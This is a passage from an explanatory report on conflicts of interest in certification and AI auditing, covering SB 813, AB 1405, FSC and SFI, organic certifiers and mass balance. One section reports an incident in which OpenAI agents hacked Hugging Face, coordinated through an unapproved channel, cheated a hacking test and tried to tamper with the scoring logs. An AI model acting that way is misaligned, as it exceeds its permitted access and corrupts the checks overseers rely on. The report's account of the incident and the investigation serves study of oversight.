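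Organic farmers in the United States and much of the European Union also choose and pay an approved certifier. In Denmark, however, government inspectors check organic farms, so farmers can't look for a more lenient inspector.

Fairtrade producers and traders also pay for certification, but most deal with a single certifier, FLOCERT, which Fairtrade International owns. A cooperative that dislikes FLOCERT's findings is unlikely to be able to switch certifiers and keep the label, which removes much of the pressure on FLOCERT to please its clients. However, the Fairtrade system earns licence fees from sales of labelled goods, so FLOCERT's owner has its own interest in keeping producers certified.

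In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not directly hire the auditor. The Danish and Fairtrade arrangements are at least partial exceptions. In both, the applicant has little choice of auditor, though Fairtrade producers still pay for their audits.

### What California's fee rules stop and what they leave

SB 813 allows an independent verification organization (IVO) to take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", according to the text on GovBuddy. The IVO may not accept terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. The state agency must consider this rule when it writes the criteria for designating IVOs.

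The rule stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report or withholding the fee after a bad one. This is useful because plants in Gujarat could make an auditor's payment depend on what the report said. But the developer still chooses the IVO and can choose another next time, so the rule leaves *V* in the honesty condition almost unchanged. Suppose a developer pays an IVO $500,000 for an audit, whatever it finds, and plans four more audits on the same terms. The contract complies with the law, but a critical report could still cost the IVO $2 million in future fees.

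A fee set at "market rates" may not cover a thorough audit. In Gujarat, the market rate for an audit was 24,000 rupees, but doing one properly cost about 40,000. If competition pushed the price of AI audits below the cost of thorough testing, an IVO could charge the market rate, skip some tests and still satisfy the fee rule.

Under SB 813, the criteria must address whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the developer's control, and the agency must consider conflicts in its procedures for suspending an IVO. A strict California agency could use this broader language to write rules limiting repeat contracts or the share of income an IVO earns from one client, but the law does not require it to.

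Another clause would give developers facing large claims good reason to want a favourable audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

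AB 1405 goes further on conflicts of interest. Under the final text on CalMatters, a registered auditor may not take a covered audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. The auditor may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety controls can't audit them.

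Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit. The audit firm may not assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after finishing an audit. The final law has no such waiting period. Individual auditors who hope to work for the developer could become lenient, much as firms do when they hope for another contract. The risk seems higher in a small field where developers and auditors want people with the same skills.

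### Fees and conflicts in the other AI schemes

Applicants for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay their certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such certifiers, describes income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality. It bars a certifier from certifying a management system within two years of advising on it, but still lets the client choose the certifier. A developer that wants an AIUC-1 certificate also commissions its own audit.

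The EU AI Act bars notified bodies from consulting work that might compromise their independence. A provider that needs a notified body can generally choose which one to hire, except when the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. Illinois requires large developers to commission a yearly audit, which gives auditors steady work but lets each developer choose its auditor.

A more recent American commitment follows the same pattern. On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that calls for outside assessment of the companies' safety controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that all six have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

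Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system, so her company could gain from rules that favour accredited auditors. She is still right about the gap, because under the accord a developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and announce that it had kept its promise.

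Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, want stricter limits. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and other members of the team should disclose any they hold. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. They also say payment should never depend on the result, but they consider that insufficient because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report.

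An audit firm should also avoid "material revenue dependence" on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues set no figure for AI because there are so few frontier developers. If an audit firm worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and earned the same from each, each would provide about 17% of its income. The firm would need other clients to meet either limit, and a higher limit would allow more of the dependence the rule is meant to prevent.

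The paper called for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. The six companies have promised to hire their own auditors by the same date.

### Evaluators who live on grants and free credits

Some AI evaluators rely on donations instead of fees. Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) does not sell the audits it promotes. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that AVERI had $7.5 million at launch, out of a planned $13 million. The donors included charitable funders, current and former employees of frontier developers, and AIUC. Since AIUC's business depends on demand for AI assurance, it benefits if AVERI persuades people that audits are necessary.

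A donor who fears AI might prefer alarming findings, so charitable money can push evaluators towards severity as well as leniency. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Although such ties aren't evidence that an evaluator's findings are wrong, they are a reason for it to disclose its funders and publish its methods.

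Developers can also support an evaluator without paying it. Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, coordinating through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

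The three investigators could not read everything themselves, so they used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. A version of the same model had taken part in the hack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also limited its request to events between 7 and 13 July.

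The company under investigation had therefore picked the investigators, set the period, supplied the main tool and covered the largest known cost. The report was still unflattering. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings describes agents that within four hours found a universal way to cheat on a hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. METR also stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

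Credits for running a model are less tempting than a fee, because an evaluator can't use them to pay salaries. The hack was also public knowledge, so a lenient report would have risked METR's reputation. A routine evaluation before a release gets much less attention. The case shows that an evaluator that depends on a developer's help can still publish harsh findings, but one well-known incident is weak evidence about ordinary audits.

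Such support is evidently not rare. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports the theft of credits that an unnamed developer, possibly OpenAI again, had given METR for free. A non-profit that lost this help might have to drop its largest investigations.

Access matters even more than credits. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need good relations with developers to see future models, which can implicitly pressure them to soften what they publish. For an evaluator that charges nothing, *V* is the value of being invited back. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding if they think the evaluator had too much to lose, but the developer can still decline to invite the evaluator back.

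Public funding also removes the fee. The UK AI Security Institute gets about £66 million a year from the British government, but it still needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release. The EU has gone further by giving experts a way to get information that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. According to The Next Web, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established in June 2026, can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if a third of its members agree.

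### The case for letting applicants pay

The applicant is an obvious candidate to pay for an audit, because it gains from the label and can pass the cost on to customers who value the label. Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for audits of some of the world's richest companies. Buyers could pay instead, but each would prefer to let another buyer pay and then read the result.

A direct contract also makes access easier. Frontier developers hold secrets that thieves and rivals want, so they will probably show more to a firm they have vetted than to a stranger. An auditor also needs time to learn how a company works, and replacing it every year would lose much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues accept this point for complex audits and suggest assigning auditors for longer periods.

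A developer about to release a model can also hire an auditor in days, while a public body might take months to approve the contract. Fathom, which campaigns for private verification, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that governments can't keep pace with AI but that companies can't be trusted to grade their own work. Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, so strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave some developers with nobody qualified to hire.

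The cost argument supports making developers pay for audits, but not letting them choose the auditor. A developer could pay into a pool and let somebody else choose. The Gujarat reforms cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and had benefits tentatively put at $7,300, so better audits can be worth a higher price even if the exact figures are doubtful. An organisation that keeps a list of approved auditors could also assign one quickly.

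Access is the more serious difficulty. A developer that dislikes its assigned auditor could delay interviews, provide incomplete records or cite security as a reason to refuse a test. AI auditors need much more help from the company than Gujarat's auditors, who needed only a sample of smoke or waste water. Independent assignment is therefore unlikely to work unless developers are required to cooperate.

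### Pooled money and assigned auditors

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company, including industry levies, pools run by regulators, and payment by insurers or large business customers. They see promise in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. That incentive works only if the insurer bears a good part of the losses itself. An insurer that also wants to sell many policies may have reason to accept a reassuring audit. The paper recommends research into these models but does not choose one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

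*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes putting the money in a fund run by an independent non-profit. Competing companies that pool their money can run into antitrust law, and the plan presents independent management as a way to ease that concern. But if developers still choose the assessor, pooling the money does not stop them from looking for a favourable one. Duflo and colleagues similarly argued that in Gujarat, a fixed fee without random assignment of auditors would have left plants looking for favourable auditors.

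The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the closest AI counterpart to the Gujarat reforms. A neutral federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would help pay for the system but would not choose their own auditors. If the clearinghouse also decided who got the next assignment, an auditor would have much less reason to please the company it was auditing.

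The main weakness is that the fee would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse and hire its own auditor. In Gujarat, the regulator assigned auditors to the treated plants and the law required audits, although about 30% of those plants still filed nothing each year. To reach a developer that opts out, Congress would have to require audits, as Illinois has done, and let the clearinghouse assign the auditors.

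## Competition between certifiers and between labels

When applicants can choose their auditor, auditors compete for them. In American organic farming, dozens of certifiers apply the same federal rules, so a farmer who wants an easier audit has to find a certifier that reads or enforces those rules loosely. A timber company can also switch to a label with different rules.

Certifiers can compete on price, speed or knowledge of the applicant's trade with little harm, but competing on leniency weakens certification. Leniency is profitable if the label's users can't tell a strict certifier from a lax one and nobody punishes the lax one. Competition between labels is harder to judge, because a second label with weaker rules may take members from a stricter one but may also bring in companies that would otherwise have done nothing.

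### An industry label against an activist label

*Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) models a market in which an activist group runs one label and an industry association runs another. The activists want to maximise total environmental improvement, and the association wants to maximise total profit. In the model, both labels are honest and buyers understand exactly what each requires, so any harm comes from competition rather than fraud or confusion.

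Let *s* be the improvement a label requires and *θ* what each unit of improvement costs a particular firm. Buyers pay *p*(*s*) for a product that meets the standard and *p*(0) for one without a label. If there is only one label, a firm joins it when this leaves more profit than staying out:

*θ* < (*p*(*s*) − *p*(0)) / *s*

The price rises with *s*, but more and more slowly, so a stricter standard attracts fewer firms. The activists therefore have to weigh each firm's effort against the number of firms that take part. The association cares about the gap between price and cost. If each had the market to itself, the association would set a weaker standard than the activists, under fairly general assumptions about how costs vary between firms.

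When the association adds its label to a market that already has the activists' label, some firms switch from the activists' strict standard to the association's easier one because it leaves them more profit, and some firms that had no label join the easier one. Fischer and Lyon's example uses *p*(*s*) = ln(1 + *s*), with firms' costs spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. In the table, total improvement is each standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it.

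| Labels on the market | Activist standard | Firms using it | Industry standard | Firms using it | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist only | 9.0 | 15.6% | – | – | 1.4 |
| Industry only | – | – | 2.2 | 43.2% | 0.9 |
| Both | 9.0 | 8.4% | 1.5 | 42.3% | 1.4 |

The strict label loses nearly half its firms, and the association sets its own standard more than a quarter lower than it would if it had the market to itself. The newly labelled firms exactly offset the loss, but only because costs are spread evenly. In simulations with other cost patterns, the second label tended to help when a few firms could improve cheaply and most could not, since very few firms would have adopted a strict label alone. It did harm when most firms had similar costs, because the two labels competed for the same firms.

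The effect of a competing label also depends on how much more buyers will pay for larger improvements. In one simulation, buyers paid a large premium for a small improvement and not much more for a big one. Shoppers who look for any green logo probably behave somewhat like this. In that simulation, the activist label's share fell from 80% of firms to 20% when the industry label arrived, even though the activists had relaxed their standard to compete. Industry profits rose in every simulation, so an industry association has a reason to launch its label even when doing so harms the environment.

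In practice, buyers often don't know what a label requires. Fischer and Lyon cite a 2011 model by Harbaugh and colleagues in which this uncertainty lets competition undermine the value of labelling altogether. Excluding industry labels would not solve everything. *Inefficient NGO labels*, a later theoretical paper, finds that competing non-profit labels also produce the wrong mix, and that an established label may narrow what it covers to keep rivals out.

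### FSC against the industry-backed labels

Environmental groups including Greenpeace and WWF helped set up FSC in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit. A year later the American Forest & Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave its members more flexibility. PEFC later endorsed SFI. By about 2012, FSC covered 143 million hectares worldwide, and SFI and the other PEFC labels covered 232 million, according to figures that Fischer and Lyon cite.

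FSC's supporters called SFI a sham, while researchers disagreed about whether the rivalry was pushing standards up or down. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) traces much of the disagreement to different ideas of what makes a standard strict. It distinguishes between how many issues a standard addresses, how many of those have mandatory requirements, and how demanding each requirement is. It then compares FSC's American standard with SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016.

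The range of issues that FSC and SFI covered barely changed, although both labels began to address carbon emissions in 2010. Both added mandatory requirements, but FSC added more, so both standards became stricter and the gap between them widened. Judge-Lord and colleagues call this pattern "upwardly divergent". FSC's additions were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. The two labels differed on many issues, including limits on clearcuts and on logging near streams.

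| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Converting forest to other uses | Ban, with narrow exceptions for conservation | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally set aside for conservation; the oldest trees stay standing | Support for conservation programmes, with no duty to identify or restore old growth |
| Endangered species | Survey for vulnerable species or assume they are present | Programme to protect endangered species at known sites |
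| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | Written policy committing the company to recognise and respect rights |
| Public reporting | Public and private land | Public land only |

So there was no race to the bottom in the written rules in these years. This doesn't refute Fischer and Lyon, whose model compares markets with and without a rival, not how standards change over time. Without competition from FSC, SFI might have become stricter still, or it might never have existed. The widening gap does fit the model's idea that rival labels differentiate themselves. Judge-Lord and colleagues left out how rigorously auditors apply the rules, and a company could gain more from a lenient audit than from a weak rule.

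### Moving to another certifier

Applicants who fail with one American organic certifier may apply to another at any time. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which accredits the certifiers, requires applicants to name every certifier they have applied to before and to hand over any notice of refusal.

In January 2021, for example, the certifier Ecocert ICO inspected a feed and seed company in Thayer, Kansas, and cited 23 violations, including the use of prohibited substances, according to USDA's *Administrator’s Decision* (2023). Ecocert ICO was about to close, so the company had already applied to the certifier's parent, Ecocert, which refused the application. USDA revoked the company's certificate that July. In December the late owner's son applied to a third certifier under the name Thayer Feed and Seed 2, and a year later he applied to a fourth as JK Organics.

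Both refused. On the last application he had marked "N/A" beside the questions about earlier certification, but the address, telephone number and email address were the same as before. The certifier also found the old company names in Kansas business records. He argued on appeal that he had nothing to do with the old company, but USDA rejected the argument.

Price can also lead a company to look for a new certifier. Heritage Fresh Farms, a Florida produce broker, said it left Oregon Tilth in 2023 because it would have had to pay again to renew so soon after its first certification. Quality Certification Services then refused to certify it because it had sold zucchini from uncertified growers as organic, and USDA's *Administrator’s Decision* (2024) upheld the refusal. Oregon Tilth had meanwhile turned down the broker's sister company, and USDA's *Administrator’s Decision* on that company's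 appeal shows that OneCert also turned it down.

The system worked in these cases, but they are a skewed sample because USDA publishes a decision when a refused applicant appeals, and an applicant who finds a willing certifier has nothing to appeal. When the Vander Eyk dairy lost its organic certificate in 2007, it said it was already working with another certifier and expected to be back within weeks. "This is not uncommon," Vander Eyk said, in a quotation reproduced by Daily Kos. It is unclear whether the dairy succeeded.

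Certifiers have disagreed about what the rules allow. In 2013, USDA's inspector general found that three of six certifiers let dairy farms keep converting conventional animals to organic milk production, while the other three did not. A farmer whom one certifier turned down could have gone to another without hiding anything. USDA closed this gap with a new rule in 2022.

Other rules make it harder to escape a bad record. After a revocation, neither the company nor anyone "responsibly connected" with it can get a certificate for five years. That group includes its managers and anyone who owns at least 10% of its voting stock. A public database lists revoked companies, and the third certifier used it to catch the Kansas applicant. Under USDA (2012) instructions, a company that changes certifiers must apply as a new applicant. FSC's five-year disclosure rule serves the same purpose. None of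 these rules stops an applicant from picking the most lenient certifier at the start, or from leaving before an audit it expects to fail.

Banning moves between certifiers would be unreasonable. About 50 producers and handlers had to find another certifier when USDA revoked the accreditation of the California Organic Farmers Association in 2010, according to Food Safety News' *Growth of USDA Organic Not Without Speed Bumps* (2010). Certifiers also openly recruit each other's clients. CCOF, a large organic certifier, waives its $350 application fee for anyone switching from a competitor.

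### Freedom of method in California

SB 813 could create competition between certifiers and between labels at the same time. Because each IVO applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, two IVOs with the same state designation could apply tests of very different difficulty. A developer choosing an IVO would therefore be partly choosing a standard, as a forestry company does when it chooses between FSC and SFI.

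A good argument for this freedom is that nobody has settled on the best way to test AI systems. CDEI expected new firms to bring better techniques and warned against making accreditation so demanding that it keeps them out. One IVO might use written questions to test whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, while another might give experts two weeks to try to get that help from it. If both tested the same models and published the results, the state could learn which method found more dangers. The law already requires the agency to revise its criteria as practice improves.

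But SB 813 doesn't set up any such comparison. IVOs' yearly reports will summarise their methods, but the text on GovBuddy lets them redact trade secrets. A developer could run the published benchmarks privately and then hire the IVO whose test its model passes. It could also hire several IVOs and advertise the best result, since SB 813 doesn't require developers to disclose an earlier failed audit.

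Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one IVO's test, and the results are independent. A developer that tries four IVOs then has a 76% chance of passing at least one test (1 − 0.7⁴). Real tests would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but repeated attempts would still help the developer even if every IVO were honest.

The 2025 version of SB 813 gave developers a near-complete defence against injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned of a "race to the bottom", because certifying bodies that compete for clients have an incentive to lower their standards. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of those bodies.

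By July 2026, the bill included a state commission that would write a minimum compliance standard and a stricter safety standard (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). Legislators dropped the commission and both standards in August. Under the final law, an audit counts only as evidence in court, so a lenient audit is worth less to a developer than it would have been under the 2025 version of the bill. But no common standard limits how lenient IVOs can be.

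The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs. An IVO needs no minimum experience, record of similar work, accreditation or independent validation of its methods, and the law does not say how the agency should judge whether a proposed benchmark is technically sound. This is a fair description of the statute, although the agency could add such requirements itself. The alliance would rather rely on companies' own risk management and impact assessments. In the same letter, it welcomed the removal of the state standards, which would have given all IVOs a common set of standards to apply.

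The California Chamber of Commerce gave a similar warning about the companion bill, AB 1405. Its representative told a July 2025 hearing that a registry without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated report. The Transparency Coalition, which sponsored AB 1405, argued that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give investors, and called the bill "a good first step". The Chamber later objected to SB 813 on the grounds that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI.

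Supporters of SB 813 answered that fixed technical rules would soon be out of date. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, praised a system in which the state would set the desired outcomes and independent experts would verify them. That defence suited the July draft better than the final law, which leaves much more to the experts. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney says IVOs will have to use "credible methodologies", but the agency has not yet decided which methodologies qualify.

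Competition may also weaken auditors' training. Professional bodies have begun to sell AI audit credentials and may compete by making them cheaper and faster to earn. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) describe this risk in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* and want governments to set minimum training requirements.

### ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and SOC 2

A company that sells AI agents can already choose between several marks, including ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and SOC 2. Many business customers ask for SOC 2, an older type of report for which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls for security and, if the supplier wants, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC 2 produces an auditor's report, not a certificate, but suppliers often advertise it with a badge.

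SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 overlap on security, data protection and risk assessment, but they involve different checks. Suppose a customer-service agent might reveal one customer's account details to another. A SOC 2 auditor would check who can access the customer database. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that the company had assessed the risk and chosen controls for it. AIUC-1 testers would try to make the agent reveal the details. Only the AIUC-1 test shows directly how the agent behaves, so a buyer who asks only for "a certificate" lets the vendor choose the evidence that is easiest to produce.

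Fischer and Lyon's model fits this market only loosely, because the marks don't form a simple ranking from weak to strict and a vendor can hold all three. But if buyers pay about the same for any mark, vendors have little reason to add one that is harder to earn. Firms likewise left the activist label in the simulation where a small improvement earned most of the premium.

Certifiers also compete to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO does not require them to be accredited, so a firm can sell certificates without showing anyone that it meets ISO/IEC 42006. Buyers who want proof that it does have to check that the certifier is accredited.

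### What has limited the race

A single regulator can set minimum standards for every certifier. USDA can bar a company from the whole organic market, not just from one certifier's client list, and it can settle disputes about what a rule means. Its organic enforcement rule (Federal Register, 2023) covers certifiers' staff qualifications, staff training and unannounced inspections. But enforcement can be slow. According to USDA's *Oversight Update*, a certifier facing suspension keeps its accreditation and may continue certifying while it contests the decision at a hearing.

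California's agency could set a similar floor by making every IVO run a common set of tests and letting each add its own. Developers would have less to gain from shopping around, and IVOs could still experiment. The agency could also make IVOs ask applicants about earlier audits, as organic certifiers must.

Large buyers can limit the race to the bottom by refusing to treat labels as equivalent. After a Greenpeace campaign against Kleenex, its maker Kimberly-Clark agreed in 2009 to favour FSC-certified wood fibre. For years LEED, the American green-building rating, gave its certified-wood point only for FSC wood. This pressure can fade. Fischer and Lyon describe how an industry coalition attacked LEED's restrictions on some plastics and forest products and promoted a weaker rating, Green Globes. In 2016 LEED opened a pilot route that also accepted SFI wood. A hospital group buying AI agents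 could name the tests it wants in its contracts, but a small clinic would probably have to accept whichever label the vendor offers.

Published comparisons help buyers and honest applicants tell certifiers apart. The Cornucopia Institute, an organic watchdog, ranks certifiers, and its *A Farmer’s Plea for Certifier Transparency* explains that those that approve hydroponic farms and other disputed operations go in the lowest tier. Organic labels have to identify the certifier, so a determined shopper can use the ranking. But campaigners write many of these comparisons and have favourites. The Sierra Club acknowledges that the notes in its comparison of FSC and SFI highlight FSC's strengths and do not cover all of FSC's shortcomings.

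IVOs' yearly reports could support a similar ranking in California, but summaries of methods would not show which IVO finds the most problems. A fairer comparison would give several IVOs the same model with known flaws and publish how many of the flaws each one found.

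## What the certificate covers and leaves out

A certifier checks only the sites, products, systems, versions and risks within the certificate's scope. The applicant usually proposes that scope and can propose only the part of its business most likely to pass. Even if the audit is strict and the certificate is accurate, buyers may then assume that the auditor's findings about that part apply to the whole company.

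### Certifying one part of a forest

PT Industrial Forest Plantation (IFP) holds a licence to grow pulpwood on 100,989 hectares of Indonesian Borneo. A PEFC certificate covers 81,533 of them, according to Mongabay's *Green labeler PEFC under fire for certifying Indonesian firm clearing orangutan habitat* (2025). The other 19,456 hectares, nearly a fifth of the concession, could not qualify because they lost natural forest after December 2010, the cut-off date in Indonesia's PEFC-endorsed standard.

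The campaign group Earthsight says IFP cleared nearly 22,000 hectares of natural forest between 2016 and 2022 alone. That is more than the total area the certificate excludes, so either the two sides define natural forest differently or the certificate covers some recently cleared land.

IFP's certifier, Mutu International, recorded the clearing of 3,176 hectares in 2022 and 2023 as major nonconformities and told IFP to stop and to plan restoration. It still found that the company complied with the standard, because the areas cleared after 2010 were outside the certified scope.

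PEFC, which owns the standard, replies in *The 'Paradox' of Certification* (2025) that the cut-off date keeps wood from recently cleared land out of certified supply chains, so nobody can clear a forest and then sell the plantation's wood under the label. That is correct if auditors keep that wood separate from certified wood. But the rule only withholds the label from that wood. A company that clears another 1,000 hectares outside the certified boundary keeps the certificate for the land inside, and any extra income from it.

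Earthsight (2026) and other organisations asked PEFC in January to revoke the certificates of major deforesters and to bar any company whose corporate group had cleared natural forest since 2010. Their letter also named PT Mayawana Persada, which controls a concession of more than 138,000 hectares. In its reply, PEFC (2026) accepted that partial certification "raises legitimate integrity and perception concerns" in Indonesia. It promised extra short-term safeguards there and said it was considering rules for whole corporate groups. It also repeated, correctly, that a certificate is not approval of anything outside the audited scope, but a shopper could not learn this from the logo.

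### FSC's rule for the rest of the company

FSC also certifies individual forests, but it sets a minimum standard for what the company does elsewhere. FSC's *Policy for Association* lists six unacceptable activities:

- illegal logging or trade in forest products
- converting natural forest
- destroying high conservation values, such as the habitat of rare species
- violating workers' rights
- violating customary or human rights
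- using genetically modified organisms in forestry, except for research

The policy applies to a company's whole corporate group, including operations without a certificate. Before 2023, FSC defined a group mainly by majority ownership. It now looks at who controls a company, which makes it harder to move destructive logging into a firm that is separate on paper.

Anyone can send FSC an allegation with evidence against a company. FSC first encourages the two sides to talk, then assesses the evidence, with independent investigators if necessary. An expert panel can decide that FSC should stay associated with the company, with or without conditions, or recommend disassociation, which needs the board's approval. Disassociation ends all of the corporate group's certificates and its right to use FSC's name. The group can return only after completing a remedy plan.

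The Korindo Group, an Indonesian-South Korean company, went through this process after the campaign group Mighty Earth complained in 2017. Investigators found that Korindo had cleared 30,000 hectares of rainforest in Papua, failed to consult local communities properly about oil palm plantations and compensated them unfairly, according to Eco-Business' *FSC expels palm oil giant Korindo amid rights, environmental issues in Papua*. FSC doesn't certify oil palm, so an audit confined to certified forests could have missed all of this.

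In 2019, FSC let Korindo stay associated on condition that it repair the damage and improve. Two years later, FSC (2021) announced that it was ending the association because the two sides could not agree on how to verify Korindo's progress. Korindo said that the decision was a surprise and that it had fulfilled every agreed step. FSC terminated Korindo's certificates on 16 October 2021, about four years after the complaint. It never published the original investigation report because of a disagreement with the company.

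The policy can reach beyond a certificate's scope and affect what companies do with uncertified wood, but it works slowly and depends heavily on outsiders to notice the damage. For example, the pulp company APRIL, from which FSC had earlier disassociated, was trying to return when it announced in May 2026 that it planned to buy from suppliers including IFP and Mayawana Persada. FSC kept APRIL's return on hold while it looked into the plan (FSC, 2026). FSC can hold recent forest clearing against the company itself, whereas PEFC's cut-off date for clearing decides which land qualifies. FSC is therefore not necessarily more lenient, even though its own cut-off date, the end of 2020, is ten years later than PEFC's in Indonesia.

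### Mixing certified and uncertified material

A single product can also be partly certified. Under mass balance, Fairtrade lets companies mix certified and uncertified ingredients as long as farmers have sold an equivalent volume on Fairtrade terms for each labelled product (Fairtrade, 2026). It allows this for cocoa, tea, sugar and fruit juice, which mills and factories routinely mix.

Suppose a chocolate maker buys 30 tonnes of Fairtrade cocoa and 70 tonnes of ordinary cocoa. Ignoring losses in processing, it may label 30 tonnes of its output as Fairtrade, whether or not it mixes the two. If it mixes them evenly, the labelled 30 tonnes contain 9 tonnes of Fairtrade cocoa and 21 tonnes of ordinary cocoa, and the other 21 tonnes of Fairtrade cocoa go into products without the label. If it processes the beans in separate batches, the labelled chocolate could contain only Fairtrade cocoa or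 none.

The farmers sold 30 tonnes on Fairtrade terms, and shoppers bought 30 labelled tonnes. Because the label mainly concerns the terms of sale, mass balance can support most of the label's claims, but not a claim about the beans in a particular bar, such as that no child helped to harvest them.

A product can differ greatly from what its certificate describes. Rainforest Alliance's *Cocoa* acknowledges that under mass balance, companies have assigned certificates from one country's farms to beans that uncertified farmers grew in another. Consumer NZ explains that on some Fairtrade products, an arrow beside the logo means that the ingredients may be mixed, but this small mark warns only shoppers who already know what it means.

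The rules can also change when certified supplies run short. New EU organic rules delayed certification and left some farms temporarily without organic status, so Fairtrade International granted an exception in October 2025. Fairtrade (2026) says it let companies use mass-balance cocoa in place of physically traceable Fairtrade organic cocoa.

The FSC Mix label works in two main ways, according to FSC UK's *What do the FSC labels mean?*. Under the percentage system, at least 70% of the material must be FSC-certified or recycled, and the company can label all of its output. The credit system sets no minimum for any one product, but the company may label only part of its output. As in the cocoa example, a mill that used 30 tonnes of certified fibre and 70 tonnes of other fibre could label about 30 tonnes of paper, and a labelled sheet might contain no certified fibre.

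FSC requires the uncertified part to be controlled wood, meaning that someone has assessed it as having a low risk of coming from five kinds of source, including illegal logging and forests being converted to plantations. This is a much weaker check than forest certification, but it does stop companies from using the label to sell just any wood. Shoppers who want certified wood in the product itself can look for the FSC 100% label.

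### When felling moves outside a carbon project

A forest carbon project earns credits for the trees it saves inside a set boundary. Leakage is any increase in emissions that the project causes outside that boundary. Farmers who can no longer clear land inside may clear land elsewhere, which carbon accountants call activity shifting. In market leakage, the project reduces the supply of timber, the price rises, and loggers with no connection to the project cut more trees elsewhere.

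Suppose a project correctly claims a reduction of 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide inside its boundary but pushes felling elsewhere that releases 500 tonnes. The atmosphere is only 300 tonnes better off. Standard owners try to correct for this with a deduction:

credits = reduction inside the boundary × (1 − leakage rate)

With an assumed leakage rate of 10%, the project receives 720 credits for a benefit of 300 tonnes. The true rate in this example is 500 ÷ 800, or 62.5%. The auditor could measure every tree inside the boundary correctly and still approve more than twice as many credits as the benefit justifies.

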